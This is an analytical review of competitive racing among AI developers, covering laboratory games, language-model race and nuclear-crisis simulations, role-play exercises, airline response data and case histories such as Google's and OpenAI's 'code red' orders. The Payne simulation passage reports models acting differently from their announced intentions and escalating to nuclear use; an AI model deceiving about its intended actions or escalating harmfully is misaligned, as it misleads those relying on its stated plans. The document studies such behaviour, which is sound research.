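Developers may find it harder to cooperate than the players did. In the experiment, a player who defected and then returned to cooperation kept only the few points already gained, and 85 per cent of early breakdowns ended with both players cooperating again. A developer that races for three months, by contrast, keeps its technical lead after it slows down. The players could also see each other's moves perfectly, which developers cannot. When cooperation broke down for good, it usually did so in the last three seconds, and a pact between developers would similarly be weakest when a decisive capability is close.

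Companies sometimes cooperate when they can respond quickly. Friedman and Oprea give the example of a computer system, introduced in the early 1990s, that let US airlines change their fares rapidly and monitor their rivals'. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped airlines keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion. Fast monitoring can therefore help rivals keep to an agreement, whether or not it benefits anyone else.

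### From anonymous players to companies

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In the AI race, the prize was £2 and a setback cost little more than that. Participants earned an average of about $15 in the attrition experiment and $17.50 in the continuous prisoner's dilemma. People may gamble with such sums for amusement, and Friedman and Oprea attribute some of the odder behaviour in their sessions partly to boredom. The high rate of Unsafe play at a 90 per cent maximum risk is therefore weak evidence that executives would accept a similar chance of ruin.

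Anonymity also matters. Players couldn't talk, and in the attrition and cooperation experiments they usually faced someone new each round, so they had no reputation to protect. The heads of frontier developers know one another, make public promises and expect to meet again, which could make them more cooperative or let them hold grudges. They also answer to boards and investors, who may block or demand reckless decisions.

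A less obvious difference is how much practice the players had. Friedman and Oprea based their main results on rounds 13 to 32, after behaviour had settled, and Oprea and colleagues used the last ten of their 20 rounds. The close match with theory therefore comes from people who had already had many rounds to learn from their mistakes. Players in the AI race ran it only once, as developers will, and their behaviour was much noisier.

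For these reasons, the direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to companies than its size. Faster responses probably help developers cooperate too, because a cheater gains less when rivals respond sooner, whatever the stakes and whoever is playing. But an 89 per cent cooperation rate in a laboratory can't be used to estimate how often developers would keep an agreement.

None of these experiments includes a shared hazard. Researchers could add one by changing a single rule of the AI race, so that either player's Unsafe moves could wipe out both players' earnings. This would test whether people become more careful when a rival's recklessness can ruin them, or decide that their own care makes too little difference.

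## Simulations with language models and role-play exercises

Researchers can run a race between language models hundreds of times, change the rules between runs and read the explanations the models generate for their moves, which they can't do with the heads of AI companies. In role-play exercises, people act as governments and companies and work through years of imagined AI development in a few hours. With both methods, it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from the situation and how much from the players or designers.

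### Can a language model follow the race?

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues had language models play the race between Safe and Unsafe development that two of them, Fernández Domingos and Han, had run with people. A model can produce a valid move every round without keeping track of who is ahead, so they first audited whether a model could follow the game. They put 41 kinds of question to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and scored 685 answers.

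| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final scores | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model could recite the rules but usually failed to apply them as the race went on. Accuracy rose from 52 to 76 per cent when the question included a correct calculation. If a model can't work out that it is behind, its Unsafe moves aren't a response to falling behind, even if they look like one.

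Pham and colleagues also varied how they presented the game without changing the game itself. Rewording a question changed the model's answer in 12 of 41 cases, but only 3 of those changes affected whether the answer was correct. When they gave the model a card listing the immediate results of each move, its rate of Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent, but the margins of error overlap. In another test, they replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the game through eight different stories. The choice of story affected the model's moves when P meant Safe, but not when Q did. They treat this result with caution because the design didn't fully separate the effect of the letters from other differences between runs, and the model had failed the comprehension test for this version.

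The audit covered only Qwen. Pham and colleagues then compared seven other models with people. Those models may follow the game better, but the study doesn't establish this.

### Similar averages, different play

Each of the seven models played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. Pham and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict a player's next move, and the other columns show how much its predictions relied on each piece of information. The player's own last move and the round number account for the rest.

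| Player | Unsafe choices | Rival's last move | Position in the race | Maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% | 22% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | 27% | 17% |
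| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% | 40% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but the rival's last move helped predict people's choices far more than it helped predict the model's. GPT-5-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 also chose Unsafe at similar average rates, but position mattered most for one model's choices and the rival's last move mattered most for the other's.

Some of these percentages are weak evidence. For people and the two nano models, the predictions were little or no better than guessing. The 43 per cent for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because the model played against a copy of itself, and both chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The rival's last move therefore mostly indicated the level of risk.

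The models' responses to risk are easier to compare. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe 54 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 57 per cent. When it was 10 per cent, GPT-5.4-nano's rate was still 58 per cent, but Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time. Testing only at the highest risk would have missed this difference.

People also varied more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns and found all 11 among the human players, whereas every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two. Each model was given a short description of the executive it was playing, and changing this from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitude to risk made almost no difference.

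### Adding more rivals

Several of the formal models predict that a race becomes more dangerous as the number of developers grows. Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players, but only with the two nano models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84 and 87 per cent of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players.

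These results do not test the theory, because adding players also changed the payoffs. Under the game's formula, if everyone chooses Safe, each player earns a third of a point per round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four and loses a fifth of a point in a group of five. The instructions also grew longer as players were added, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

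The effect of position depended on the description of the executive. With no description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent in the lead, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. With the most daring descriptions, it chose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time in last place and 63 per cent in the lead. Unsafe moves are faster, so players that choose them often are more likely to be in the lead, and the reversal therefore doesn't show that leading made the model bolder.

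### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

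GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its announcements 75 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Claude and 50 per cent for Gemini. Claude kept to its announcement in 84 per cent of its milder moves, but went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its more extreme ones. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced. These gaps are a limited test of bluffing, because under the rules a rival saw the announcement only after the turn was over, so it could affect later trust but not the rival's move in that turn.

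Deadlines coincided with large changes in behaviour. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, while Claude won all six of its games. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight and Claude won two of six. In one game over mineral deposits, whoever held more territory on turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Friedman and Oprea saw a milder version of this in people, whose cooperation usually broke down for good only in the last few seconds.

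However, the deadlines were part of scenarios that also differed in other ways. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate the two.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side moved to a milder action 25 per cent of the time. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, an accident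 escalated a less extreme move by GPT-5.2, which had chosen tactical strikes in one case and a final warning in the other.

### How much the rules decided

Payne suggests that training may make it hard for the models to surrender, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's rules are a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and territory decided the game. According to the instructions, a state that backed down would lose its allies or have its government destroyed. By the critical-risk rule, any risk is worth taking when conceding is as bad as disaster, and in some of these scenarios it was nearly as bad.

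An AI developer that concedes usually keeps its staff, its customers and a chance to catch up. A fairer test for developers would therefore let the side that concedes keep something of value, and would vary how much it keeps.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay objects more broadly that abstract scenarios offer little insight into how real crises escalate. His own simulations use specific scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, and he gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games. Over hundreds of runs, nuclear weapons usually appeared when one side was about to lose a conventional war, and their use generally remained limited. The runs most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, whereas one side always won in Payne's games.

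The difference suggests that scenario design strongly affects how a simulated crisis ends, but it doesn't show which design is closer to reality. Keay reports that exercises with people also linked nuclear use to imminent defeat in a conventional war. But he had given the model lessons from war games, so the two results are less independent than they seem.

Newer models have also replaced the three that Payne tested and several that Pham and colleagues tested. Models within each study behaved so differently from one another that there is little reason to expect their successors to behave as they did.

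### Role-play with people

Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State developed Intelligence Rising, the best-documented role-play about an AI race. On its *Intelligence Rising* page, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) describes the game as a way for decision-makers to test their assumptions. Typically, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort without knowing what the others are doing, and it can keep some of its choices secret. Teams can win individually, but they can also all lose together, a shared hazard that the laboratory race left out.

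*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. The groups that played included AI companies, think tanks, insurers and university classes. In 39 of the games, at least some players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

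Racing was destabilising in these games, and in most of them companies advanced faster than governments could respond. Government policies tended to address the previous problem and soon became outdated. International agreements repeatedly emerged, even after a race had begun, but they did not end the competition, and there were doubts about whether they would last. Cyber operations were important, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the direction of a game completely.

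Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so how often governments fell behind depends partly on the rules. Facilitators also strongly influence the results, because they decide whether a policy works, what happens when a government tries to nationalise a company, and how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. A facilitator who thinks such systems are dangerous will run games in which racing ends badly more often.

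The three facilitators helped design the game, shared lessons with one another and were among the study's authors. They filled in a standard report for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI is common. Such players may be quicker than a typical executive to see the case for an agreement.

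Other exercises add little about races between developers. In December 2024, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran a three-hour game in which 30 students and staff played world powers, technology companies, an activist and a journalist. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes war games in which people play alongside or against characters run by language models, but it is about teamwork in intelligence analysis. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Technology Strategy Roleplay presented a game, Science 2030. According to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), it explores the next five years of AI in science.

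### Testing an agreement before developers sign it

None of these studies can estimate how often developers will escalate. Under the same rules, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash chose it 100 per cent of the time. More runs would measure each model's behaviour more precisely, but would not show which model, if either, behaves like a company.

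Simulations are more useful for finding possibilities that nobody had considered. Keay describes the aim of his work as exploration, not prediction. Suppose two developers plan to limit their training runs and report to each other every three months. Before they sign, teams of people and language models could be told to cheat as they play out the agreement. If one team in fifty evades the limit by renting chips through a subsidiary, the designers have found a loophole, however unusual that team was. They could then require reports from subsidiaries and run the exercise again with different models, reworded instructions and new facilitators. If no team then got round the rule, the developers would have some reason to trust the design, but they would still have to judge each other's intentions from what they know of each other.

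## Market data on how firms answer rivals

US airlines are well suited to studying how companies respond to rivals because the same few carriers meet on many routes, their fares are public, and the trade press reports their moves. Starting in the early 1990s, Ming-Jer Chen and colleagues used these reports to list airlines' competitive moves and their rivals' responses. They generally counted a later move as a response when the press linked it to the earlier one. This method rules out many coincidences, but it relies on journalists' judgement and misses responses that airlines kept quiet.

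### Which moves draw a response

Strategic moves commit more resources than tactical ones, such as a fare cut, and are harder to undo. *Action Characteristics as Predictors of Competitive Responses*, from 1992, found that strategic moves drew fewer and slower responses. So did moves that took a lot of effort to carry out. Moves that affected more competitors drew more responses, as did moves in markets that mattered more to those competitors.

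However, airlines with a high stake in the market under attack responded slowly, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. This may be because responding costs them more. If a route brings in half of an airline's revenue, matching a 10 per cent fare cut gives up about 5 per cent of total revenue, before counting any passengers the airline keeps by matching. If the route brings in a twentieth, matching gives up only 0.5 per cent.

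How hard a move is to reverse also affects whether rivals respond. Chen and MacMillan (1992), in *Nonresponse and Delayed-Response to Competitive Moves*, studied irreversibility as a way for an attacker to avoid or delay retaliation, and found that rivals were less likely to respond to moves that would be costly to undo. Chen, Venkataraman and colleagues (2002), in *The role of irreversibilities in competitive interaction*, separated two sources of irreversibility and found that they had opposite effects. Internal commitment comes from moving resources inside the company, and public commitment comes from publicity.

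| Feature of the move | Responses | Speed of response |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic, not tactical | Fewer | Slower |
| Takes a lot of effort to carry out | Fewer | Slower |
| In a market important to rivals | More | Slower |
| High internal commitment | Fewer | Slower |
| High public commitment | More | Faster |

If AI developers behave like airlines, a heavily advertised launch should provoke rivals more than a data centre built with little publicity. The lesson from crises between states is that a public promise makes a threat more believable, but publicity also puts the rival under pressure to respond.

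Companies outside the airline industry are often slow to respond too. *Response to Competitive Entry* (1998) describes a puzzling finding from earlier research that established firms usually reacted to a new product only after a significant delay, even when they could easily have cut their prices. A developer that does nothing in the month after a rival's release may therefore still be planning a response.

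### Awareness, motivation and capability

In 1996, Chen proposed three conditions for a response: the firm must be aware of the rival's move, have a reason to respond and be able to do so. The detection lag concerns the first condition, since a developer can't respond to a training run it doesn't know about. A developer that sells mainly to programmers may know about a rival's new video generator but have no reason to respond. Another developer may want to match a rival's much larger model but lack the chips.

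Chen and Miller (1994), in *Competitive attack, retaliation and performance*, had already tested a similar idea. They started from theories of motivation which imply that a firm retaliates only if the attack is visible, the firm can easily respond in kind, and the market is important to it. If each condition is scored from 0 to 1 and a response depends on all three, it makes sense to multiply the scores. An attack that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would then get 0.08, compared with 0.63 if the scores were averaged. Multiplying implies that an attacker could avoid retaliation just by being hard to notice.

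Gao (2016) reviews this research in *Underlying Mechanism behind Word Responses in Competitive Dynamics* and reports that visibility, ease of response and the importance of the market each made retaliation more likely. That doesn't establish that all three are necessary. The account can also explain almost any outcome after the event, because someone can always say that a developer that failed to respond lacked motivation. To test it, researchers would have to measure the three conditions before the rival moved.

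How rivals respond also depends on who attacks. Gao's review reports that Smith, Grimm and Gannon found in 1992 that rivals were more likely to respond to a market leader and to imitate it, but they didn't respond any faster. Firms with a history of cutting prices drew quicker responses, though not more of them.

The effect of growth on rivalry is less clear. Smith and colleagues found that firms in a growing industry, electronics manufacturing, responded more often than airlines or computer retailers, but more slowly and with less imitation. A 2008 study by Derfus and colleagues linked high demand to fewer responses, possibly because firms in a growing market have other ways to expand. AI is growing quickly, so the two findings lead to opposite predictions about how often AI developers will respond to rivals.

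In 2000, Lee and colleagues studied long-distance telephone companies, personal computer makers and brewers. According to Gao, they found that the first firm to introduce a product lost its advantage sooner when rivals responded faster. If this holds for AI, a developer that expects rivals to catch up within weeks has less reason to take risks to be first.

### Firms that meet in many markets

A firm that competes with the same rival in several markets may hold back in one for fear of retaliation in another. Suppose breaking an unspoken truce would gain a firm 12 in market A and 5 in market B, and retaliation would cost it 10 in each market where it occurs. If the rival retaliates only in the market under attack, the firm gains by attacking A. But if any attack brings retaliation in both markets, attacking both would gain the firm 17 and cost it 20, so it does better to keep the truce.

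Contact in a second market doesn't deter an attack if both markets are like A, because the firm would gain 24 by attacking in both and lose only 20 to retaliation. More contact helps only if the loss from retaliation exceeds the gain from attacking in some markets, so the number of markets where two developers meet is, alone, a poor guide to whether they will hold back.

According to Gao's review, Young, Smith and Simon found in 2000 that firms that competed with each other in more markets responded to each other less often but faster. This fits a truce that firms rarely break and quickly defend. Frontier developers also compete in several markets, including chatbots, coding tools and business services, so they may have similar reasons for restraint. But a truce over prices protects profits and wouldn't necessarily make developers more careful about safety.

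### Replies in words, and moves without a response

Companies can also respond by announcing what they might do. When McDonald's tested pizza in some restaurants in 1989, Pizza Hut promised a war wherever McDonald's sold it. Gao calls this a *word response*. The term doesn't cover announcements of moves that a firm has already made or is about to make, so an AI developer would be giving a word response if it promised to build a better model some day, but not if it announced a launch for tomorrow.

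Gao collected 2,943 competitive moves by 20 consumer electronics manufacturers between 2007 and 2014 from news databases and company websites. Gao counted every sampled firm that sold in the affected market as a possible responder to each move, which gave 37,535 observations. The firm did not respond in 90.08 per cent of them, responded with an action in 7.66 per cent and responded with words in 2.26 per cent, so nearly a quarter of all responses were verbal.

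A strategic attack by a rival raised the rate at which companies responded with words by about 34 per cent, and a purely verbal attack raised it by about 42 per cent. Companies that met their rivals in more markets were also more likely to respond with words. They may do this when matching the attack would be slow or might start a costly fight. An AI developer that responds publicly to a rival's new model could therefore be trying to avoid escalation.

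Ninety per cent of the responses came within 14 days, but an average response time can be misleading because it leaves out moves that nobody has answered yet. Suppose a researcher follows each of ten price cuts until a rival responds or 30 days pass. Rivals respond to five, after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 days, so the average response time is 6 days. The other five go unanswered. The researcher has watched for a total of 180 days and seen five responses, or one for every 36 days of watching. Gao uses this kind of calculation to estimate the chance of a response on a given day if none has come yet.

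Even so, Gao's figures probably make responses look faster than they were. Response time is measured from the attacker's most recent move, so a slow response to one move can look like a fast response to the next. The average firm made a move about every 20 days across all its markets. The data also contain 3,722 responses but only 2,943 moves, so some moves must have counted as responses to more than one rival or in more than one market.

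### What the AI series measure

The measures people often use to follow competition in AI can all move together without any developer responding to another. These measures are who has the best model, how far behind open models are, how much companies spend and what they charge.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index, which can be used to count how often the leading developer changes. Frequent changes could come from developers responding to their rivals or simply from fixed release schedules. For example, if three developers each released a model every six months, two months apart, and each new model was the best so far, the lead would change every two months.

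If one developer reacts to a rival by releasing its model a month early, the rival's lead lasts one month and the new leader's lasts three, so the average lead is still two months. A count of lead changes can therefore miss the response. Some lead changes may also be measurement error, because the gap between two models on the index may be smaller than the uncertainty in their scores.

*Open-weight models* are models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their lag is the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. A shorter lag may mean that open-weight developers are responding faster, but it can also mean that closed developers are waiting longer before releasing models. Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in January and a matching open-weight model is released in July. The lag is six months if the closed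 developer releases its model immediately, but three months if it runs safety tests until April, even though the open-weight developer was no faster.

Capital spending measures commitment, but comparing totals shows only that companies moved in parallel. Large technology companies may all build data centres because demand for AI is growing, investors are willing to fund them or more chips are available. They also use these data centres for ordinary cloud services. A change to one company's plans soon after a rival's announcement would be better evidence of a response, particularly if demand hadn't changed.

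Price cuts are easier to study, since they are visible and a rival can copy them in days. But the cost of running models also falls for everyone, so a cut that follows a rival's may not be a response to it. Suppose developer A cuts the price of its coding model, and B then cuts its own by 40 per cent. If B also cuts the price of its image model by 30 per cent, although A doesn't sell one, lower costs probably explain most of the coding cut too, leaving only about 10 percentage points that could be a response to A. This assumes that the costs of both models fell equally.

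### Two releases in one week

When two developers release models in the same week, the second may be responding to the first. But both may also have received new chips from the same supplier the previous autumn and finished training at about the same time, or both may have wanted a model ready for the same conference. This is an *identification problem*, because several causes would produce the same data.

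Coincidence alone can produce many apparent responses. If a developer has four rivals and each releases ten models a year on random dates, there is a 54 per cent chance that at least one rival will release a model in the week after the developer's own launch. Within two weeks, the chance is 78 per cent. To show that developers respond to each other, a researcher would therefore have to show that releases cluster more than chance predicts, and then rule out shared causes.

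The order of releases doesn't show whether one was a response to another either. A developer that hears a rival will launch on Thursday may launch on Tuesday to get attention first, so its response comes before the rival's move. Frontier models also take months to train, so a developer that responds with one within a week must already have had it nearly ready. It can only have changed the release date, the price or the amount of final testing.

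Dated internal plans would best show whether a release was a response to a rival. If a developer had always planned to release on 7 March, a rival's launch on 5 March didn't cause the release. If it had planned to release on 20 March and moved the date to 7 March after the rival launched, it was probably responding. Chip delivery records and training start dates would show whether a shared shipment explains the timing. Comparing years when the conference fell on different dates would show whether releases moved with it.

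To find out whether the developer also cut its testing short, a researcher would need the list of tests it had planned and a record of which ones it completed. The length of the testing period isn't enough, because a developer with better tools can run the same tests in less time.

Researchers could also look for accidents that delay only one developer. Suppose power failures at one developer's data centres delay its releases by six weeks on average, and its rivals' next releases slip by an average of one week. If the failures affected the rivals in no other way, the rivals responded by delaying about one week for every six. The method works only if rivals hear about the delay in time to change their plans, and with so few frontier developers, it could take years to collect enough accidents. An internal order that names a rival, as OpenAI's "code red" reportedly did, can reveal a motive without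 such statistics, but only for one case.

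## Case histories of escalation and exit

Internal memos and later interviews help explain why developers escalated in four episodes between 2022 and 2025. The evidence is less complete for four start-ups that stopped trying to build the most capable models: Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and 01.AI.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's leaders saw it as a threat to their search engine. On 21 December, *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) summarised a New York Times report that they had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, and opened it to the public in March.

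In response to ChatGPT, Google moved teams from their existing work to new AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* reports that the "code red" order also meant that, within months, Google had to put generative AI into every major service with more than a billion users.

It is less certain that Google gave up caution. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the company's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" in 2022, and that in a different world Google would probably have launched it a few months later. Bard came out a few months after ChatGPT, so the emergency may have changed the launch date less than it seems. But Google did launch Bard with known faults. *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight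 Bard's flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) notes that Pichai was still openly emphasising them in April 2023.

Google took a long time to recover. Its first Gemini model, released in December 2023, led to a backlash over inaccurate images and text, and some users of its search engine got AI summaries with advice to eat glue. By October 2025, however, Gemini had 650 million monthly users.

The dates in this case are reliable, but the evidence for the internal order comes mostly from unnamed sources. Pichai spoke on the record, though nearly three years later, and he had an obvious reason to describe a late launch as a careful one.

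### Responses to DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that it said rivalled OpenAI's o1 and had cost far less to build. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, updated its main model two days later. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most people in China are on holiday. Baptista (2025), in *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3*, took the unusual date as a sign of the pressure on Alibaba.

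The nine-day figure assumes that Alibaba was responding to R1. But Alibaba compared its new model with DeepSeek's V3, which came out in December, and DeepSeek had also launched a popular assistant on 10 January. If Alibaba was responding to the assistant, it took 19 days, and if it was responding to V3, it took about a month. Both companies' models must already have been well advanced when R1 appeared.

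In the United States, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded after a week by calling R1 impressive and promising "much better models", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). He also wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini and made it free to use. OpenAI had said the previous year that o3-mini would come out at the end of January, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI releases cheaper model in wake of DeepSeek*, so the timing may not have been a response to R1, though R1 might still explain why the model was free.

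Some Chinese start-ups gave up exclusive control of their technology. The Star's *Open-source models and fresh funding* (2025) describes Zhipu and StepFun releasing models that anyone could use and modify. MiniMax had done so in January, shortly after DeepSeek released V3, and its founder said he wished he had done it from the start. Moonshot released a reasoning model at the same time as DeepSeek's R1, too early to be a response to it.

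DeepSeek's V2 model started a price war in 2024, in which its rival Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97 per cent, according to Reuters' *Alibaba launches new AI version 'better' than DeepSeek* (2025). In 2026, several Chinese firms prepared launches for around the same time as DeepSeek's next model.

The release dates are public and well established, but reporters mostly inferred the motives from the timing. The exceptions are Altman's post and the MiniMax founder's remark.

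### Meta's offers and the counter-offers

Meta's Llama 4 models had a disappointing reception in April 2025. About ten weeks later, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. Meta also began making very large offers to researchers at other developers.

Altman said in June that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that OpenAI was making counter-offers. By the end of the month, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff that the company was adjusting its pay. OpenAI therefore responded within weeks, but the exact delay is hard to measure because the dates of private offers are rarely known.

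Defending against such offers can cost more than making them. Suppose Meta offers ten researchers $50 million each, or $500 million in total. If OpenAI doesn't know who will get the next offer, it may have to raise pay more widely. An extra $1 million for each of 1,000 employees would cost it $1 billion.

Goldman reports that by December dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta's laboratory or for Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, but doesn't say how many went to each. The evidence for this case is the least reliable of the four escalation cases because the contracts are private and the best-known figure came from the head of OpenAI, the company that was losing staff.

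### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a code red and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI set aside several projects, including advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and AI agents for shopping and healthcare, and that Altman meant to delay them, not scrap them. Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, reported that OpenAI announced its first advertising tests on 16 January, 46 days after the memo.

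OpenAI was already developing GPT-5.2 when it declared the code red. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but that the model had been "in the works for a while". Outside customers had been testing it for several weeks, and Kahn (2025) infers from this in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI finished the model before the memo.

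The code red could still have affected the release date. Some employees wanted to postpone GPT-5.2 to improve it further, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*. If managers refused because of Gemini 3, they were responding to a rival.

On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9 per cent of the time, compared with 53.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Altman said that Gemini 3 had done less damage than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red by January. It was still in force in early February, when Simo said she hoped a new model would end it. In *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red* (Heath, 2026), she said it applied only to ChatGPT and the product research teams, not to long-term research. The code red therefore mostly moved effort within the company. *After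 code red, OpenAI sees 10% ChatGPT growth* (Business Today, 2026) suggests that it worked, though ChatGPT might have grown anyway.

Anthropic responded to the return of advertising by promising to keep its chatbot free of adverts. It ran a campaign about the promise, and Altman called the campaign dishonest.

The evidence for OpenAI's code red is better than for Google's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) and other reports again relied on unnamed sources for the memo, but Simo and Altman both discussed the order publicly. Their claim that it didn't set the model's release date is harder to check, because OpenAI wouldn't have wanted to admit rushing a model out.

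### Three start-ups whose leaders moved to larger firms

Inflection made a chatbot called Pi and raised $1.3 billion in 2023. On 19 March 2024, only 12 days after Inflection announced a new model, Microsoft announced that it had hired several of the start-up's employees, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. No single move by a rival explains the departures, so there is no response time to measure.

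Microsoft paid $650 million for Inflection's team and a non-exclusive licence to its technology, according to a Reuters figure in TechRepublic's *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger*. Inflection stopped chasing superintelligence, as Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) describes it, and turned to software for businesses. In August 2024 it limited free use of Pi, partly to reduce the number of chips it needed. It has since returned to consumers with Pi Journeys, according to thenote.app's *Inflection AI returns*, but that summary is undated and so is weak evidence of where the company stands now.

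Adept, which was building AI agents for office work, made a similar deal with Amazon in June 2024. Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and part of his team, and licensed its technology. Adept said its original plan would have required raising a great deal of money for its models. It kept a smaller business selling agents.

Character.AI followed in August. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google to start it, returned there with some of their researchers. Google took a non-exclusive licence and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its popular service for chatting with invented characters and said it would use other companies' models more. By 2025 its new management was presenting it as an entertainment business.

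Inflection's exit is the best documented of the three because a regulator examined it. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that hiring the team amounted to a merger, but it cleared the deal in September 2024. For Adept and Character.AI, the main sources are the companies' own announcements and press reports about the price.

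### 01.AI's retreat

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023 to build frontier models. In mid-December 2024, the company told its pre-training and infrastructure teams that it was reassigning them. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. By the end of the month, members of both teams had offers from Alibaba, a major investor in 01.AI.

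Kai-Fu Lee has given two explanations for 01.AI's pivot. In an interview on 7 January 2025, published in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, he said that only technology giants could afford to train the largest models. In July 2026, he attributed the change to the "DeepSeek moment" of 2025, according to Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026). The reorganisation began five weeks before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have caused it.

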